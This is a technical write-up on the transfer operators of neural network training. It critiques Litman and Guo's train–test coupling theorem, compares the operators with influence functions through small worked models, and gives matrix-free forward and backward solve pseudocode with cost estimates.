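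What survives is a bound for small eigenvalues. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|G\,h\| \le \int_s^T \|J_Q\|\,\big\|J_S^{\top}P\,h\big\|\,d\tau \le \Big(\int_s^T \|J_Q(\tau)\|^2\,d\tau\Big)^{1/2}\big(h^{\top}W\,h\big)^{1/2}$$

If $h$ is a unit eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue $\varepsilon$, its effect on the test outputs is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times a constant. Setting $h = g(s)$ bounds the test displacement over the whole run by the same constant times the square root of the loss removed. Litman and Guo use the smallest constant that works, which they define in terms of $G$. The constant here may be larger, but it is easier to interpret because it grows with the size of the test Jacobian and the length of the run.

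The length of the run matters a lot. In the two-weight model, the error has a fast component and a slow one. For each component, the table shows the eigenvalue of $W$ and how far one unit of that error moves the test output.

| Length of run | $W$, fast | $W$, slow | Test movement, fast | Test movement, slow | Bound for slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
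| 1 | 0.927 | 0.317 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.563 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 2.692 | 4.471 |

Early in training, the slow component has a small eigenvalue and little effect on the test output. By $T = 20$ the eigenvalues are equal, and a unit of slow error has moved the test output four times as far as a unit of fast error.

This happens in any linear model. For an error along an eigenvector of $K_{SS}$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$, $W$ has eigenvalue $\tfrac n2(1 - e^{-2\kappa T/n})$, which approaches $n/2$ if training eventually fits the error. The final movement of the test outputs is $n\|J_Q r\|/\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $r$ is the unit direction in weight space along which the model fits that error. When $\kappa$ is small, the weights have to move a long way to correct the error, and the test outputs may move with them. Litman and Guo's formula for a fully trained model with a fixed kernel has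 the same dependence. In it, independent label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds a variance of $\sigma^2\sum_j\|J_Q r_j\|^2/\kappa_j$ to the test outputs.

A small kernel eigenvalue therefore protects the test outputs only until the network fits the error in that direction. This is a good argument for stopping training early, but it doesn't explain why a network can fit all the noise and still generalise. That depends on whether $J_Q r$ is small, and $W$ contains no information about the test Jacobian.

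### Related operators with similar names

Control theorists call $W$ an observability Gramian. For a linear system whose state $x$ evolves by a propagator $P$, and in which we can measure only $C(t)\,x(t)$, the observability Gramian is $\int P^{\top}C^{\top}C\,P\,d\tau$. Its quadratic form at $h$ is the total squared measurement when the system starts from $h$. If that total is zero, we cannot tell from the measurements whether the system started at $h$ or at zero. In our case the state is the error signal and the measurement is $J_S^{\top}g$, the negative of the weights' velocity. The reservoir is the unobservable subspace, the set of error signals that we could not detect by watching the weights move.

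The term "transfer operator" has an older meaning in the study of dynamical systems. There it usually denotes the Frobenius–Perron operator, which takes a probability distribution over the states of a system and gives the distribution one step later. Venturi and Li (2022), in *The Mori-Zwanzig formulation of deep learning*, apply this operator to the layers of a network with random noise. If $p_q$ is the probability density of the activations at layer $q$, the density at layer $n$ is

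$$p_n(x) = \int p_{n|q}(x\,|\,y)\,p_q(y)\,dy$$

where $p_{n|q}$ is the probability density of reaching $x$ at layer $n$ from $y$ at layer $q$. The adjoint of this operator, the composition or Koopman operator, carries expected outputs backward from the last layer to the first.

The pairing of Venturi and Li's forward and backward operators resembles that of $v$ and $p$ in the influence calculation, but their operators act on probability densities and carry them through the layers of a network with fixed weights. Litman and Guo's $G$ acts on a finite vector of errors and carries it through training time. Results about the eigenvalues of Venturi and Li's operators don't apply to $G$, or vice versa.

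The term "propagator" needs similar care, because Litman and Guo's $P$ covers many training steps, while the propagator $\mathcal P$ in *KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) covers one pass through a sequence. *KPFlow* studies recurrent networks, which update a hidden state as they read a sequence, and $\mathcal P$ carries small changes in that state forward through the sequence. For a single step of gradient descent, Hazelden and colleagues write the change in the hidden states as $-\mathcal P\,\mathcal K\,\mathcal P^*$ applied to the error, where $\mathcal K$ corresponds to the tangent kernel. In 500 networks trained on a memory task, $\mathcal K$ had a much lower effective rank than $\mathcal P$, only about 7 even when the initial weights were large, so $\mathcal K$ rather than $\mathcal P$ limited the directions in which gradient descent could change the hidden states.

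### The train–test coupling theorem

Litman and Guo's Theorem 5.1 states that, under squared loss, a fixed matrix $A$ converts training displacement into test displacement:

$$u_Q(T) - u_Q(s) = A\,\big(u(T) - u(s)\big), \qquad A = G\,D^{\dagger}$$

Here $D^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when $D$ has one. The theorem holds however much the kernel changes, and it seems to guarantee that a network's behaviour on the training set determines its behaviour elsewhere.

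The proof is short. Under squared loss $B$ is constant, so the propagator's equation gives $K_{SS}\,P = -B^{-1}\,\partial P/\partial\tau$. Integrating over the window yields

$$D = B^{-1}\big(\text{identity} - P(T,s)\big)$$

Suppose $Dh = 0$. Then $P(T,s)\,h = h$, so an error signal that starts at $h$ ends at $h$. Write $z(\tau) = P(\tau,s)\,h$. The quantity $z^{\top}B^{-1}z$ falls at the rate $2z^{\top}K_{SS}\,z$, and integrating this gives

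$$h^{\top}W\,h = \tfrac12\big(h^{\top}B^{-1}h - z(T)^{\top}B^{-1}z(T)\big) = 0$$

Then $Wh = 0$ and, by the earlier argument, $Gh = 0$. So $Gh = 0$ whenever $Dh = 0$, which is the condition for writing $G = AD$. Applying both sides to $-g(s)$ proves the theorem.

But if $J_S$ has full row rank, then $W$ has no null space, so $D$ is invertible and we can write any matrix $G$ of the right width as $(G\,D^{-1})\,D$. An $A$ would still exist by the theorem if we replaced the test outputs with arbitrary smooth functions of the weights, unrelated to the task, so its existence is not evidence of generalisation. To construct $A$ we need $G$, and to compute $G$ we need the test Jacobians at every moment of the same run. Those require the test inputs, on which we could evaluate the network directly.

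Litman and Guo prove a result of their own that makes the limitation plain. In Theorem E.7 they take any network $F$ and any test point outside the training set, and they construct a second network

$$\widetilde F(w,z) = F(w,z) + \psi(z)\,\varphi(w)$$

where $\psi$ is a smooth bump on input space that is zero at every training input and nonzero at the test point, and $\varphi$ is a smooth function of the weights that takes different values at the start and end of training. The added term is zero on the training set for all weights, so both networks have the same training outputs and Jacobians. They follow the same path with the same losses. At the test point their displacements differ by $\psi$ times the change in $\varphi$, which we can make as large as we like. Under squared loss the coupling theorem holds for both networks, with two different matrices $A$. No measurement of the training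 side alone could tell us which one to use.

They conclude that predicting test outputs requires smoothness. More precisely, it requires a limit on how sharply the network can vary. Infinite differentiability is not enough, since both networks in the construction can have it. Their Theorem E.12 uses such a limit to bound the error on new data, assuming that the data lie on a low-dimensional surface and that the network's derivatives up to some order $m$ are bounded throughout the training run. The error bound tightens as the largest gap between training examples shrinks.

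High-dimensional data makes this difficult. On a 20-dimensional surface, halving the gap takes about a million times as many examples. Litman and Guo acknowledge that a related bound is most informative for low-dimensional data.

For other losses, the theorem can fail. With cross-entropy, $B$ changes during training, so an error signal could in principle push the training outputs away and bring them back while leaving the test outputs changed. Then $Dh = 0$ but $Gh \neq 0$, so no matrix $A$ can give the exact answer for every error signal. Litman and Guo show that the discrepancy on the actual run is at most the size of a remainder operator times the square root of the loss removed. The remainder again depends on $G$.

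They also test the coupling numerically in their Figure 2. The test displacements that $A$ predicts have a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 0.165. In this run, the change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size, so the network was far from the fixed-kernel regime.

According to the caption, the predictor "holds exactly", which is hard to reconcile with an error of 16.5%. If the loss was squared, the error should be zero under gradient flow by the theorem, so the discrepancy must come from discrete steps or from the numerical calculation of $A$. If it was another loss, the remainder could be responsible. Litman and Guo don't describe the network, the dataset or the loss behind the figure, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the figure measures how accurately they computed $A$, not how well the test outputs can be forecast,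 because $A$ already includes the test Jacobians from that run.

### What the transfer operator leaves out

A small change in the training labels changes $g(s)$ and also sends the weights along a different path, where the kernels are different. An influence calculation includes the effect of the changed kernels on the test outputs, while the transfer operator holds the kernels fixed. Multiplying the change in $g(s)$ by $-G$ therefore leaves out part of the response, because $G$ contains the kernels of the recorded run.

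The Hessian shows where the difference arises. The training gradient is $J_S^{\top}g$, and shifting the weights changes both factors. Differentiating the product gives

$$H = J_S^{\top}B\,J_S + R, \qquad R = \sum_k g_k\,\nabla^2 u_k$$

where $k$ runs over the training outputs. The first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, comes from the change in the error signal. The second part, $R$, comes from the change in the Jacobian. We can call it the residual curvature, since each term carries the error that remains on one output.

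Now move the labels by a small multiple of a vector $\delta$, under squared loss. Let $v$ be the derivative of the weights with respect to that multiple and $c$ the derivative of the error signal, so that $c = B(J_S v - \delta)$. Differentiating gradient flow gives $dv/dt = -J_S^{\top}c - Rv$, and therefore

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = B\Big(J_S\frac{dv}{dt} + \frac{dJ_S}{dt}\,v\Big) = -B\,K_{SS}\,c - B\,J_S\,R\,v + B\,\frac{dJ_S}{dt}\,v$$

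The transfer calculation keeps only the first term on the right. It omits the residual curvature, and it also omits the last term, which arises because the recorded run moves the Jacobian while the displacement $v$ is building up. The equation for the test outputs has the same structure:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(J_Q\,v) = -K_{QS}\,c - J_Q\,R\,v + \frac{dJ_Q}{dt}\,v$$

Again, $G$ contains only the first term. The other terms all involve second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and they are the first-order effect of the change in the kernels. (For a loss other than squared, $B$ would respond to the change as well.)

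Litman and Guo keep the full Hessian in their influence equation, so the influences of the previous section include all of these effects. In their main text, however, they present $G$ over the whole run as a generalisation of classical influence functions that "remains exact" when the kernel changes. $G$ is exact for the displacement of the recorded run, but generally not for the effect of changing the data.

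The omitted terms also affect stability. Under squared loss the transfer equation is $dc/dt = -\tfrac1n K_{SS}\,c$, and $\|c\|^2$ changes at the rate $-\tfrac2n c^{\top}K_{SS}\,c$, which is never positive, so the error signal in a transfer solve cannot grow. In an influence solve, a nudge to the weights follows $dv/dt = -Hv$. The Gauss–Newton part of $H$ has no negative eigenvalues, but $R$ can, because the errors $g_k$ can be positive or negative. Where $R$ outweighs the Gauss–Newton part, the nudge grows, and so does any numerical error. An influence solve can therefore be unstable even when the transfer solve on the same run is stable.

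### A model with one weight

The smallest example with a changing kernel is $F = x\,w^2/2$. Take a single training point with $x = 1$ and label $y = 1$, the loss $\tfrac12(u-y)^2$, and a starting weight of $\sqrt{0.2}$, which makes the initial output 0.1. The Jacobian is $w$, so the kernel is $w^2 = 2u$. It grows tenfold as the output rises from 0.1 to 1. Gradient flow gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(y-u), \qquad u(T) = \frac{y}{1 + (y/0.1 - 1)\,e^{-2yT}}$$

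To find the true response to a small label change, we differentiate this formula with respect to $y$ at $y = 1$. For the transfer response we use $D$, since the training output is also the output of interest. With one output and $B = 1$, $D$ is one minus the fraction of the error that remains:

$$D = 1 - \frac{1-u(T)}{0.9} = \frac{u(T) - 0.1}{0.9}$$

The table also includes an influence solve that keeps the Gauss–Newton part of $H$ and drops $R$.

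| Length of run | Transfer | Solve without $R$ | True response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.500 | 0.671 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 1.0012 | 1.0032 |

At $T = 1$ the transfer calculation gives only 58% of the true response. A higher label raises the output, which increases the kernel and so speeds up the rest of training. The transfer calculation omits this feedback because it keeps the kernel at its recorded values. Dropping only $R$ gives an answer between the transfer result and the true response, which confirms that the transfer operator omits more than the residual curvature.

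The influence solve grows at first. The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is $2u$ and the residual curvature is $u - 1$, so $H = 3u - 1$. $H$ starts at $-0.7$ and stays negative until the output reaches one third, at about $t = 0.75$. A small change to the initial weight grows by 35% over that time, then starts to shrink. The corresponding transfer solve shrinks from the beginning.

By $T = 5$ all three numbers are close to 1, partly because of the output we chose. The model has almost fitted that example's label, so its output on the example has to follow the label.

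For another output of the same model, equal to $w$ itself, the transfer response is about 50% too large even after full training, when the error on the training example and the residual curvature are both zero. At that point $w = \sqrt{2y}$, and the true response to a label change is $1/\sqrt2 = 0.707$. The transfer operator gives the total displacement of $w$ divided by the initial error, $(1.414 - 0.447)/0.9 = 1.074$. This is an average over the whole distance that $w$ travelled, whereas the influence is the slope at the end.

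### When the two agree, and why removal needs a second run

The two calculations agree on a label change if the outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is squared. The second derivatives of the outputs are then zero, so $R$ is zero and the Jacobians don't move. They also agree in the frozen-kernel limit, which sufficiently wide networks approach under suitable scaling. In these cases $P$ is a matrix exponential, and if $K_{SS}$ is invertible, the transfer operator has the closed form

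$$G = n\,K_{QS}\,K_{SS}^{-1}\big(\text{identity} - e^{-TK_{SS}/n}\big)$$

Then $A = K_{QS}K_{SS}^{-1}$, the ordinary formula for kernel regression.

Even in a linear model, reweighting an example and changing its label have different effects. In the two-weight model at $T = 1$, changing the first example's label from 1 to 0 removes its initial error signal and raises the test output by 0.079, which the transfer operator gives exactly. The influence of downweighting the example is 0.057, and removing it entirely raises the test output by 0.067.

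The numbers differ because a relabelled example continues to affect the model throughout training. If fitting the second example moves the first output away from its new label of 0, training on the first example moves it back toward 0. Reducing the first example's weight weakens this correction, and removing the example eliminates it. Reweighting changes $B$ as well as $g$, but the transfer operator keeps $B$ fixed.

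For a full removal, Litman and Guo apply the displacement identity to two runs from the same starting weights, one on the full dataset and one without example $i$. Subtracting gives

$$u_Q^{S\setminus i}(T) - u_Q^{S}(T) = G_S\,g_S(0) - G_{S\setminus i}\,g_{S\setminus i}(0)$$

The formula is exact, but $G_{S\setminus i}$ contains the propagator and kernels of the run without the example. To compute it we have to carry out that run, and then we can read the test outputs from the retrained network without using the formula. In the two-weight model, the second example's entry in $G$ is 0.655 in the original run and 0.632 after the first example is removed. Every gradient direction is the same in both runs, but the entry changes because the first example is no longer there to respond to the second.

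Replacing an example or changing its label leads to a similar formula, which we can divide into two parts. Let $S'$ be the modified dataset:

$$u_Q^{S'}(T) - u_Q^{S}(T) = G_S\big(g_S(0) - g_{S'}(0)\big) + \big(G_S - G_{S'}\big)\,g_{S'}(0)$$

Computing the first part requires only the original run and the initial error on the new example, while computing the second requires the new run. In the one-weight model at $T = 1$, lowering the label from 1 to 0.5 lowers the output by 0.249. The first part accounts for 0.195 of that and the second for 0.054.

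The same issue affects Litman and Guo's account of label noise. They write the labels as a clean signal plus noise $\varepsilon$ and use $G$ to divide the test output into a clean part and a noise part, $\tfrac1n G\varepsilon$. The two parts sum exactly to the test output, but $G$ comes from a run on the noisy labels, so both parts depend on kernels that the noise has already changed. If the clean label in the one-weight model is 0.5 and noise raises it to 1, the clean part at $T = 1$ is 0.256, whereas training on the clean label gives 0.202.

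## Applying the transfer operators without building a matrix

For 10,000 training images and ten classes, an error signal has 100,000 entries, so $D$ and $W$ have 10 billion entries each. At four bytes per entry, each matrix takes 40 gigabytes. We can answer most questions about these operators using only their products with a few vectors. Litman and Guo obtain those products in Proposition E.22 by solving linear equations along the recorded run.

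### Forward and backward solves

To find $Dh$ and $Gh$, we start an error signal at $h$ and follow it through the window:

$$\frac{dz}{d\tau} = -B\,K_{SS}\,z, \qquad z(s) = h$$

The solution is $z(\tau) = P(\tau,s)\,h$. Substituting it into the integrals that define $D$ and $G$ gives

$$Dh = \int_s^T K_{SS}\,z\,d\tau, \qquad Gh = \int_s^T K_{QS}\,z\,d\tau$$

We add up both integrals as the solve proceeds, so one forward solve gives the effect of one error signal on every training and test output.

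More often we have one test output and want to know how each of the 100,000 initial errors affected it. Let $a$ be a vector that selects the test output, or a weighted sum of several. Then we need

$$G^{\top}a = \int_s^T P(\tau,s)^{\top}K_{SQ}(\tau)\,a\,d\tau, \qquad K_{SQ} = J_S J_Q^{\top}$$

This looks like a separate solve for every $\tau$. We can avoid that by letting the start of the window vary. Define $q(\sigma)$ as the same integral taken from $\sigma$ to $T$, with $P(\tau,\sigma)$ in place of $P(\tau,s)$. Then $q(T) = 0$ and $q(s) = G^{\top}a$. The derivative of the propagator with respect to its starting time is $P(\tau,\sigma)\,B\,K_{SS}(\sigma)$, so differentiating the integral gives

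$$\frac{dq}{d\sigma} = K_{SS}\,B\,q - K_{SQ}\,a, \qquad q(T) = 0$$

This is the variation-of-constants formula run backwards. The source term contributes at every moment, and the transposed propagator carries each contribution back to the start of the window. $K_{SS}$ and $B$ appear in reverse order because we transposed their product.

For $D^{\top}a$ we use the training set as the test set, which replaces $K_{SQ}$ with $K_{SS}$. For $Wh$ the integral is $\int P^{\top}K_{SS}\,z\,d\tau$, so the deposits depend on the forward solution $z$. We run a forward solve first, and then a backward one:

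$$\frac{dm}{d\sigma} = K_{SS}\,(B\,m - z), \qquad m(T) = 0, \qquad m(s) = Wh$$

The backward solve needs $z$ at every time, so we have to save it. If we want only the number $h^{\top}Wh$, the forward solve is enough, because we can add up $\|J_S^{\top}z\|^2$ along the way.

For squared loss, the proof of the coupling theorem gives $W = \tfrac n2(\text{identity} - P^{\top}P)$, where $P$ covers the whole window. We can therefore compute $Wh$ by carrying $h$ forward to $z(T)$, carrying $z(T)$ back with no source, subtracting the result from $h$, and multiplying by $n/2$. This shortcut doesn't require saving the intermediate values of $z$.

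Litman and Guo reuse these solves in Proposition G.7 to compute a score that they also call self-influence. The score multiplies each training example's part of $Dh$ by the gradient of that example's loss at the start of the window. For $h = g(s)$, this estimates how much the loss on the example fell. It doesn't measure the effect of reweighting the example, so it differs from the diagonal entry $I_{ii}$ of the influence matrix.

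### Two sweeps over the data for each step

Every step of these solves multiplies a tangent kernel by a vector, using a VJP followed by a JVP. For a whole training set, this takes two sweeps over the data. The first computes $r = J_S^{\top}z$ by adding the VJPs of successive batches into one vector the size of the weights. The second computes $J_S\,r$, one batch of outputs at a time. The second sweep can't start until the first has finished, because an error on any training output can change any weight.

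The vector $r$ is the direction in which the error signal $z$ pushes the weights, apart from a minus sign. We can reuse it on the test inputs, where one more JVP gives $J_Q\,r = K_{QS}\,z$.

In the pseudocode below, the recorded run has $N$ steps with weights `w[k]` and step lengths `eta[k]`. We can read the weights from disk or recompute them from sparser checkpoints.

```
forward(h):                              # returns Gh, Dh and h·Wh
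    z = h;  Gh = 0;  Dh = 0;  hWh = 0
    for k = 0, 1, ..., N-1:
        r   = vjp_train(w[k], z)         # first sweep
        Kz  = jvp_train(w[k], r)         # second sweep
        Gh  = Gh  + eta[k] * jvp_test(w[k], r)
        Dh  = Dh  + eta[k] * Kz
        hWh = hWh + eta[k] * dot(r, r)
        z   = z   - eta[k] * B(k, Kz)
    return Gh, Dh, hWh

backward(push):                          # returns GᵀA, DᵀA or Wh
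    q = 0
    for k = N-1, ..., 1, 0:
        r = push(k) - vjp_train(w[k], B(k, q))
        q = q + eta[k] * jvp_train(w[k], r)
    return q
```

The function `push(k)` returns a vector the size of the weights, and it determines which product the backward solve computes:

- For $G^{\top}a$, it is `vjp_test(w[k], a)`.
- For $D^{\top}a$, it is `vjp_train(w[k], a)`.
- For $Wh$, it is `vjp_train(w[k], z[k])`, with the `z[k]` saved from the forward solve.

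We subtract in weight space before the JVP, so each backward step takes one JVP over the training data instead of two. For $D^{\top}a$ and $Wh$, we can also merge the two VJPs into one, since both are over the training set.

`B(k, x)` multiplies $x$ by the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. This matrix is as large as the kernel, but it is block diagonal, with one small block per example. For squared loss, each block divides $x$ by $n$. For cross-entropy with predicted probabilities $p$, each block sends $x$ to $(p\circ x - p\,(p^{\top}x))/n$, where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry.

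We don't need to flatten the outputs into one long column. The 2025 tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* notes that the entries of a Jacobian matrix depend on a flattening convention, whereas a VJP or JVP can take and return arrays in their natural shapes. Here `z` can be a table with a row for each image and a column for each class.

The update to `z` is stable only if the step length `eta[k]` times the largest eigenvalue of $B\,K_{SS}$ is below 2. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss–Newton matrix $J_S^{\top}B\,J_S$, so gradient descent has a similar limit on its learning rate. We therefore can't save time by solving on a much coarser grid than the training run used, unless we switch to an implicit method that solves a linear system at each step.

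### A case worked by hand

Take a linear model with two weights, training inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, and test input $(1, 1)$. With squared loss and $n = 2$,

$$K_{SS} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.01\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_{QS} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B\,K_{SS} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0.005\end{pmatrix}$$

The error on the first example decays 400 times as fast as the error on the second. Let the window run from 0 to $T = 5$.

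A forward solve from $h = (1, 0)$ gives $z = (e^{-2\tau}, 0)$, so $Gh = \int_0^5 2e^{-2\tau}\,d\tau = 1.000$. A forward solve from $h = (0, 1)$ gives $Gh = \int_0^5 0.1\,e^{-0.005\tau}\,d\tau = 0.494$. We needed two forward solves to find the two entries of $G$.

One backward solve with $a = 1$ gives both. Its equations are

$$\frac{dq_1}{d\sigma} = 2q_1 - 2, \qquad \frac{dq_2}{d\sigma} = 0.005\,q_2 - 0.1, \qquad q(5) = 0$$

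and their solutions are $q_1 = 1 - e^{-2(5-\sigma)}$ and $q_2 = 20\,(1 - e^{-0.005(5-\sigma)})$. At $\sigma = 0$ they equal 1.000 and 0.494.

For $W$, the forward solution from $(0, 1)$ supplies the source $0.01\,e^{-0.005\tau}$, and the backward solve returns $1 - e^{-0.05} = 0.049$ for the second entry. The first entry is 1.000 by the same calculation. The closed forms in Litman and Guo's Proposition H.7 agree with these results:

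| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 1.000 | 0.494 |
| $D$ (diagonal) | 2.000 | 0.049 |
| $W$ (diagonal) | 1.000 | 0.049 |

Suppose the weights start at zero and both labels are 1. The initial error signal is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, so the test output rises by $0.500 + 0.247 = 0.747$. About a third of that rise comes from the second example, although training reduced that example's loss by only 5%.

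### Checking the code

It is easy to write a backward solve that looks right but is slightly wrong. The standard check uses the definition of a transpose. For any $h$ and $a$,

$$\langle Gh,\, a\rangle = \langle h,\, G^{\top}a\rangle$$

We draw both vectors at random, compute the left side with a forward solve and the right side with a backward solve, and compare the two. With the pseudocode above, the two sides agree up to rounding error for any step length, because each backward step is the exact transpose of the corresponding forward step.

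In the worked example with 50 steps of length 0.1, $h = (1, 1)$ and $a = 1$, both sides of the check equal 1.494. If the backward code adds each deposit before applying that step's decay instead of after, the right side falls to 1.294 and the check fails. With steps a tenth as long, the faulty code would give 1.474, which is close enough to the closed form that someone could mistake the difference for discretisation error.

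In a deep network, the check also fails if the backward solve uses `w[k+1]` where the forward solve used `w[k]`. Both choices approximate the same differential equation, but mixing them means the two solves are no longer transposes of each other.

The check can't detect a mistake that the two solves share, such as a wrong $B$ or a missing group of weights. To look for such mistakes, we can compare $-G\,g(s)$ with the test displacement in the recorded run. The difference should shrink toward zero as the steps get shorter. In the worked example, the run ends with weights $(0.500, 0.247)$, so the test output is 0.747, as predicted.

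### The most test movement for the loss removed

Corollary E.23 concerns two numbers that summarise the whole window. The first is the largest squared test movement per unit of loss removed:

$$\gamma = \max_h \frac{\|Gh\|^2}{h^{\top}Wh}$$

It gives the tightest version of the previous section's bound, since the test outputs can change by at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times the square root of the loss removed.

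At the maximum, $G^{\top}G\,h = \gamma\,W\,h$. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, which iterative methods can solve using only products with the matrices. The simplest is power iteration. We start with a random $h$, compute $G^{\top}G\,h$ with a forward and a backward solve, and then solve $W\,h' = G^{\top}G\,h$ for the next vector $h'$. Repeating this turns the vector towards the maximising direction. The Lanczos method keeps information from earlier rounds and usually needs fewer rounds.

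Hazelden and colleagues have written software that does this for operators on the hidden states of a recurrent network. It wraps each operator in SciPy's `LinearOperator` class, which needs only a function that applies the operator and another that applies its adjoint. With 1,000 units, 100 input sequences and 100 time steps, the full matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries, but the software can still compute the operator's leading singular vectors.

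Most of the computation in finding $\gamma$ goes into solving a system $Wx = b$. We can do this with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only needs products with $W$, each of which takes a forward and a backward solve. If the largest eigenvalue of $W$ is $c$ times the smallest, the standard bound guarantees that about $3.8\sqrt c$ products will reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value. That is 380 products for $c = 10^4$ and 38,000 for $c = 10^8$. Litman and Guo describe the spread of the kernel's nonzero eigenvalues as typically enormous. A long window reduces the spread in $W$, because the eigenvalues of $W$ level off as training fits each direction. In the worked example, the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue is 400 for $K_{SS}$ and about 20 for $W$.

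With a single test output, we can skip the outer iteration. Then $G$ has one row, and

$$\gamma = G\,W^{-1}G^{\top}$$

One backward solve gives $G^{\top}$, and one run of conjugate gradients does the rest. In the worked example,

$$\gamma = \frac{1.000^2}{1.000} + \frac{0.494^2}{0.049} = 1.00 + 5.00 = 6.00$$

Most of the ratio comes from the second example, where $W$ is small and the maximising error signal is about ten times as large as on the first.

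Discarding directions in which $W$ has a small eigenvalue would speed up the calculation, but the bound would no longer hold. A cutoff of 0.1 would remove the second example and reduce $\gamma$ from 6 to 1. The run reduced the loss by 0.262, so the bound with $\gamma = 6$ is 1.25, which is above the true movement of 0.747. With $\gamma = 1$, the same formula gives 0.51, which is below the true movement.

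We can repair this by bounding the discarded part separately. Litman and Guo's Corollary C.2 bounds the test movement from directions with small eigenvalues, but its constant is the full $\gamma$, which we were trying not to compute. We can instead use the looser constant from the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, $\int\|J_Q\|^2\,d\tau$, which needs no products with $W^{-1}$. It equals 10 here and bounds the movement from the second example by 0.35. Adding 0.50 for the first gives a valid bound of 0.85, which is tighter than 1.25.

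### The part that training movement can't predict

The second number in Corollary E.23 is the remainder from the coupling theorem. It measures test movement that no linear function of the training movement can predict:

$$\rho^2 = \max_{Dh = 0} \frac{\|Gh\|^2}{h^{\top}Wh}$$

The condition $Dh = 0$ restricts the maximum to error signals that leave every training output at its initial value. If no such signal reduces the loss, $\rho$ is zero.

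Under squared loss, $\rho$ is always zero. For other losses it is also zero in most cases of interest, which makes it a poor diagnostic. Suppose the network has more weights than training outputs and $J_S$ has full row rank. Over a short window, $D$ is close to the window's length times $K_{SS}$, so $D$ is invertible. As the window grows, $D$ changes continuously, and we expect it to become singular only at exceptional lengths. Whenever $D$ is invertible, $h = 0$ is the only solution of $Dh = 0$, and the remainder is exactly zero.

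$D$ can instead be nearly singular. A linear predictor then exists, but it has to magnify tiny training movements. This happens even in the worked example, where the predictor is $A = (0.5, 10)$, so an error of 0.01 in the measured movement of the second training output becomes an error of 0.1 in the prediction.

The code needs a threshold below which a training movement counts as zero, and the result can depend heavily on that threshold when $W$ has small eigenvalues. We divide both the training and test movements by the square root of the loss removed. For the second example, this means dividing by 0.221, which gives a training movement of 0.224 and a test movement of 2.24. The first example's training movement is 2.00. If we treat training movements below 0.3 as zero, the second example's falls under the threshold and $\rho^2$ jumps from 0 to 5. If we instead discard small eigenvalues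 of $W$ first, we drop the second example and $\rho^2$ stays at 0. The same division amplifies numerical errors in $D$ and $G$, so the result may be mostly noise in directions where $W$ is tiny.

A penalty makes the dependence visible. For a chosen $\alpha$, we maximise

$$\frac{\|Gh\|^2}{h^{\top}Wh + \alpha\,\|Dh\|^2}$$

This needs only the products we already have, and it approaches $\rho^2$ as $\alpha$ grows. In the worked example:

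| $\alpha$ | Largest ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 3.36 |
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

The slow fall means that some test movement is predictable only from very small training movements. But the linear systems also become harder to solve. At $\alpha = 100$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue has grown from 20 to about 1,400.

Litman and Guo correctly call both numbers "one-run matrix-free quantities", because they depend only on products with the operators. But the corollary gives neither the number of products required nor a cutoff. This affects how much computation $\gamma$ takes, and the choice of cutoff can determine the value of $\rho$.

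### Counting passes and memory

The table gives the work at each time step.

| Product | Solves | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Gh$, $Dh$, $h^{\top}Wh$ | one forward | one VJP, one JVP | one JVP |
| $G^{\top}a$ | one backward | one VJP, one JVP | one VJP |
| $D^{\top}a$ | one backward | one VJP, one JVP | none |
| $Wh$ | one forward, one backward | two VJPs, two JVPs | none |

Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimate that a JVP takes about three times as long as evaluating the network and needs about twice the memory. A VJP needs one more evaluation than a JVP, to compute the intermediate values that the backward pass uses. A kernel-vector product therefore takes about seven evaluations, a little under twice the work of a full-batch gradient. As *Scalable Levenberg-Marquardt Training Framework for Deep Learning*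 (2026) explains, a VJP has to store those intermediate values, while a JVP can discard them as it goes. Processing the data in batches limits that storage to one batch at a time.

For the 10,000 images, the vector `z` takes 0.4 megabytes. With ten million weights, `r` takes 40 megabytes. Saving `z` at every step of a 1,000-step run for a product with $W$ takes 400 megabytes, so memory isn't a problem at this size.

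A forward or backward solve takes a little under twice as much computation as full-batch training for the same number of steps. Computing $\gamma$ for one test output with 100 iterations of conjugate gradients takes 201 solves, or about 350 times the training computation. A single row of $G$ takes much less computation than the summary numbers and gives more specific information.

Building the dense kernel for these images would take far more computation than the matrix-free method, because we would have to multiply the kernel by each of the 100,000 columns of the identity matrix at every step. With 100 images, the kernel has only a million entries and fits in four megabytes, so we can store $G$ and $W$, find all their eigenvalues directly, and use the results to test the matrix-free code.

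### When even one vector is too large

Applying the operators to language models is infeasible for a different reason. A network that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 outputs at every position. A billion training tokens give $5\times10^{13}$ outputs, so one error signal takes 200 terabytes. No matrix-free method can help, because the vector itself is too large.

One transfer solve would also take about 1,750 times as much computation as the training run. If the model saw each of its billion training tokens once, in batches of a million, the run had 1,000 steps. Each step of the solve has to update the error on every token, so it processes all billion tokens instead of a million.

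We can make the solve smaller by keeping only a subset of the examples in the error signal, but this leaves out the effects that the omitted examples had on the others during the run. If we keep only the second example in the two-weight model from the earlier sections, the predicted test movement at $T = 1$ is 0.316, but the true movement was 0.249. Part of the error comes from losing the first example's entry in $G$, and the rest comes from the change in the second example's entry.

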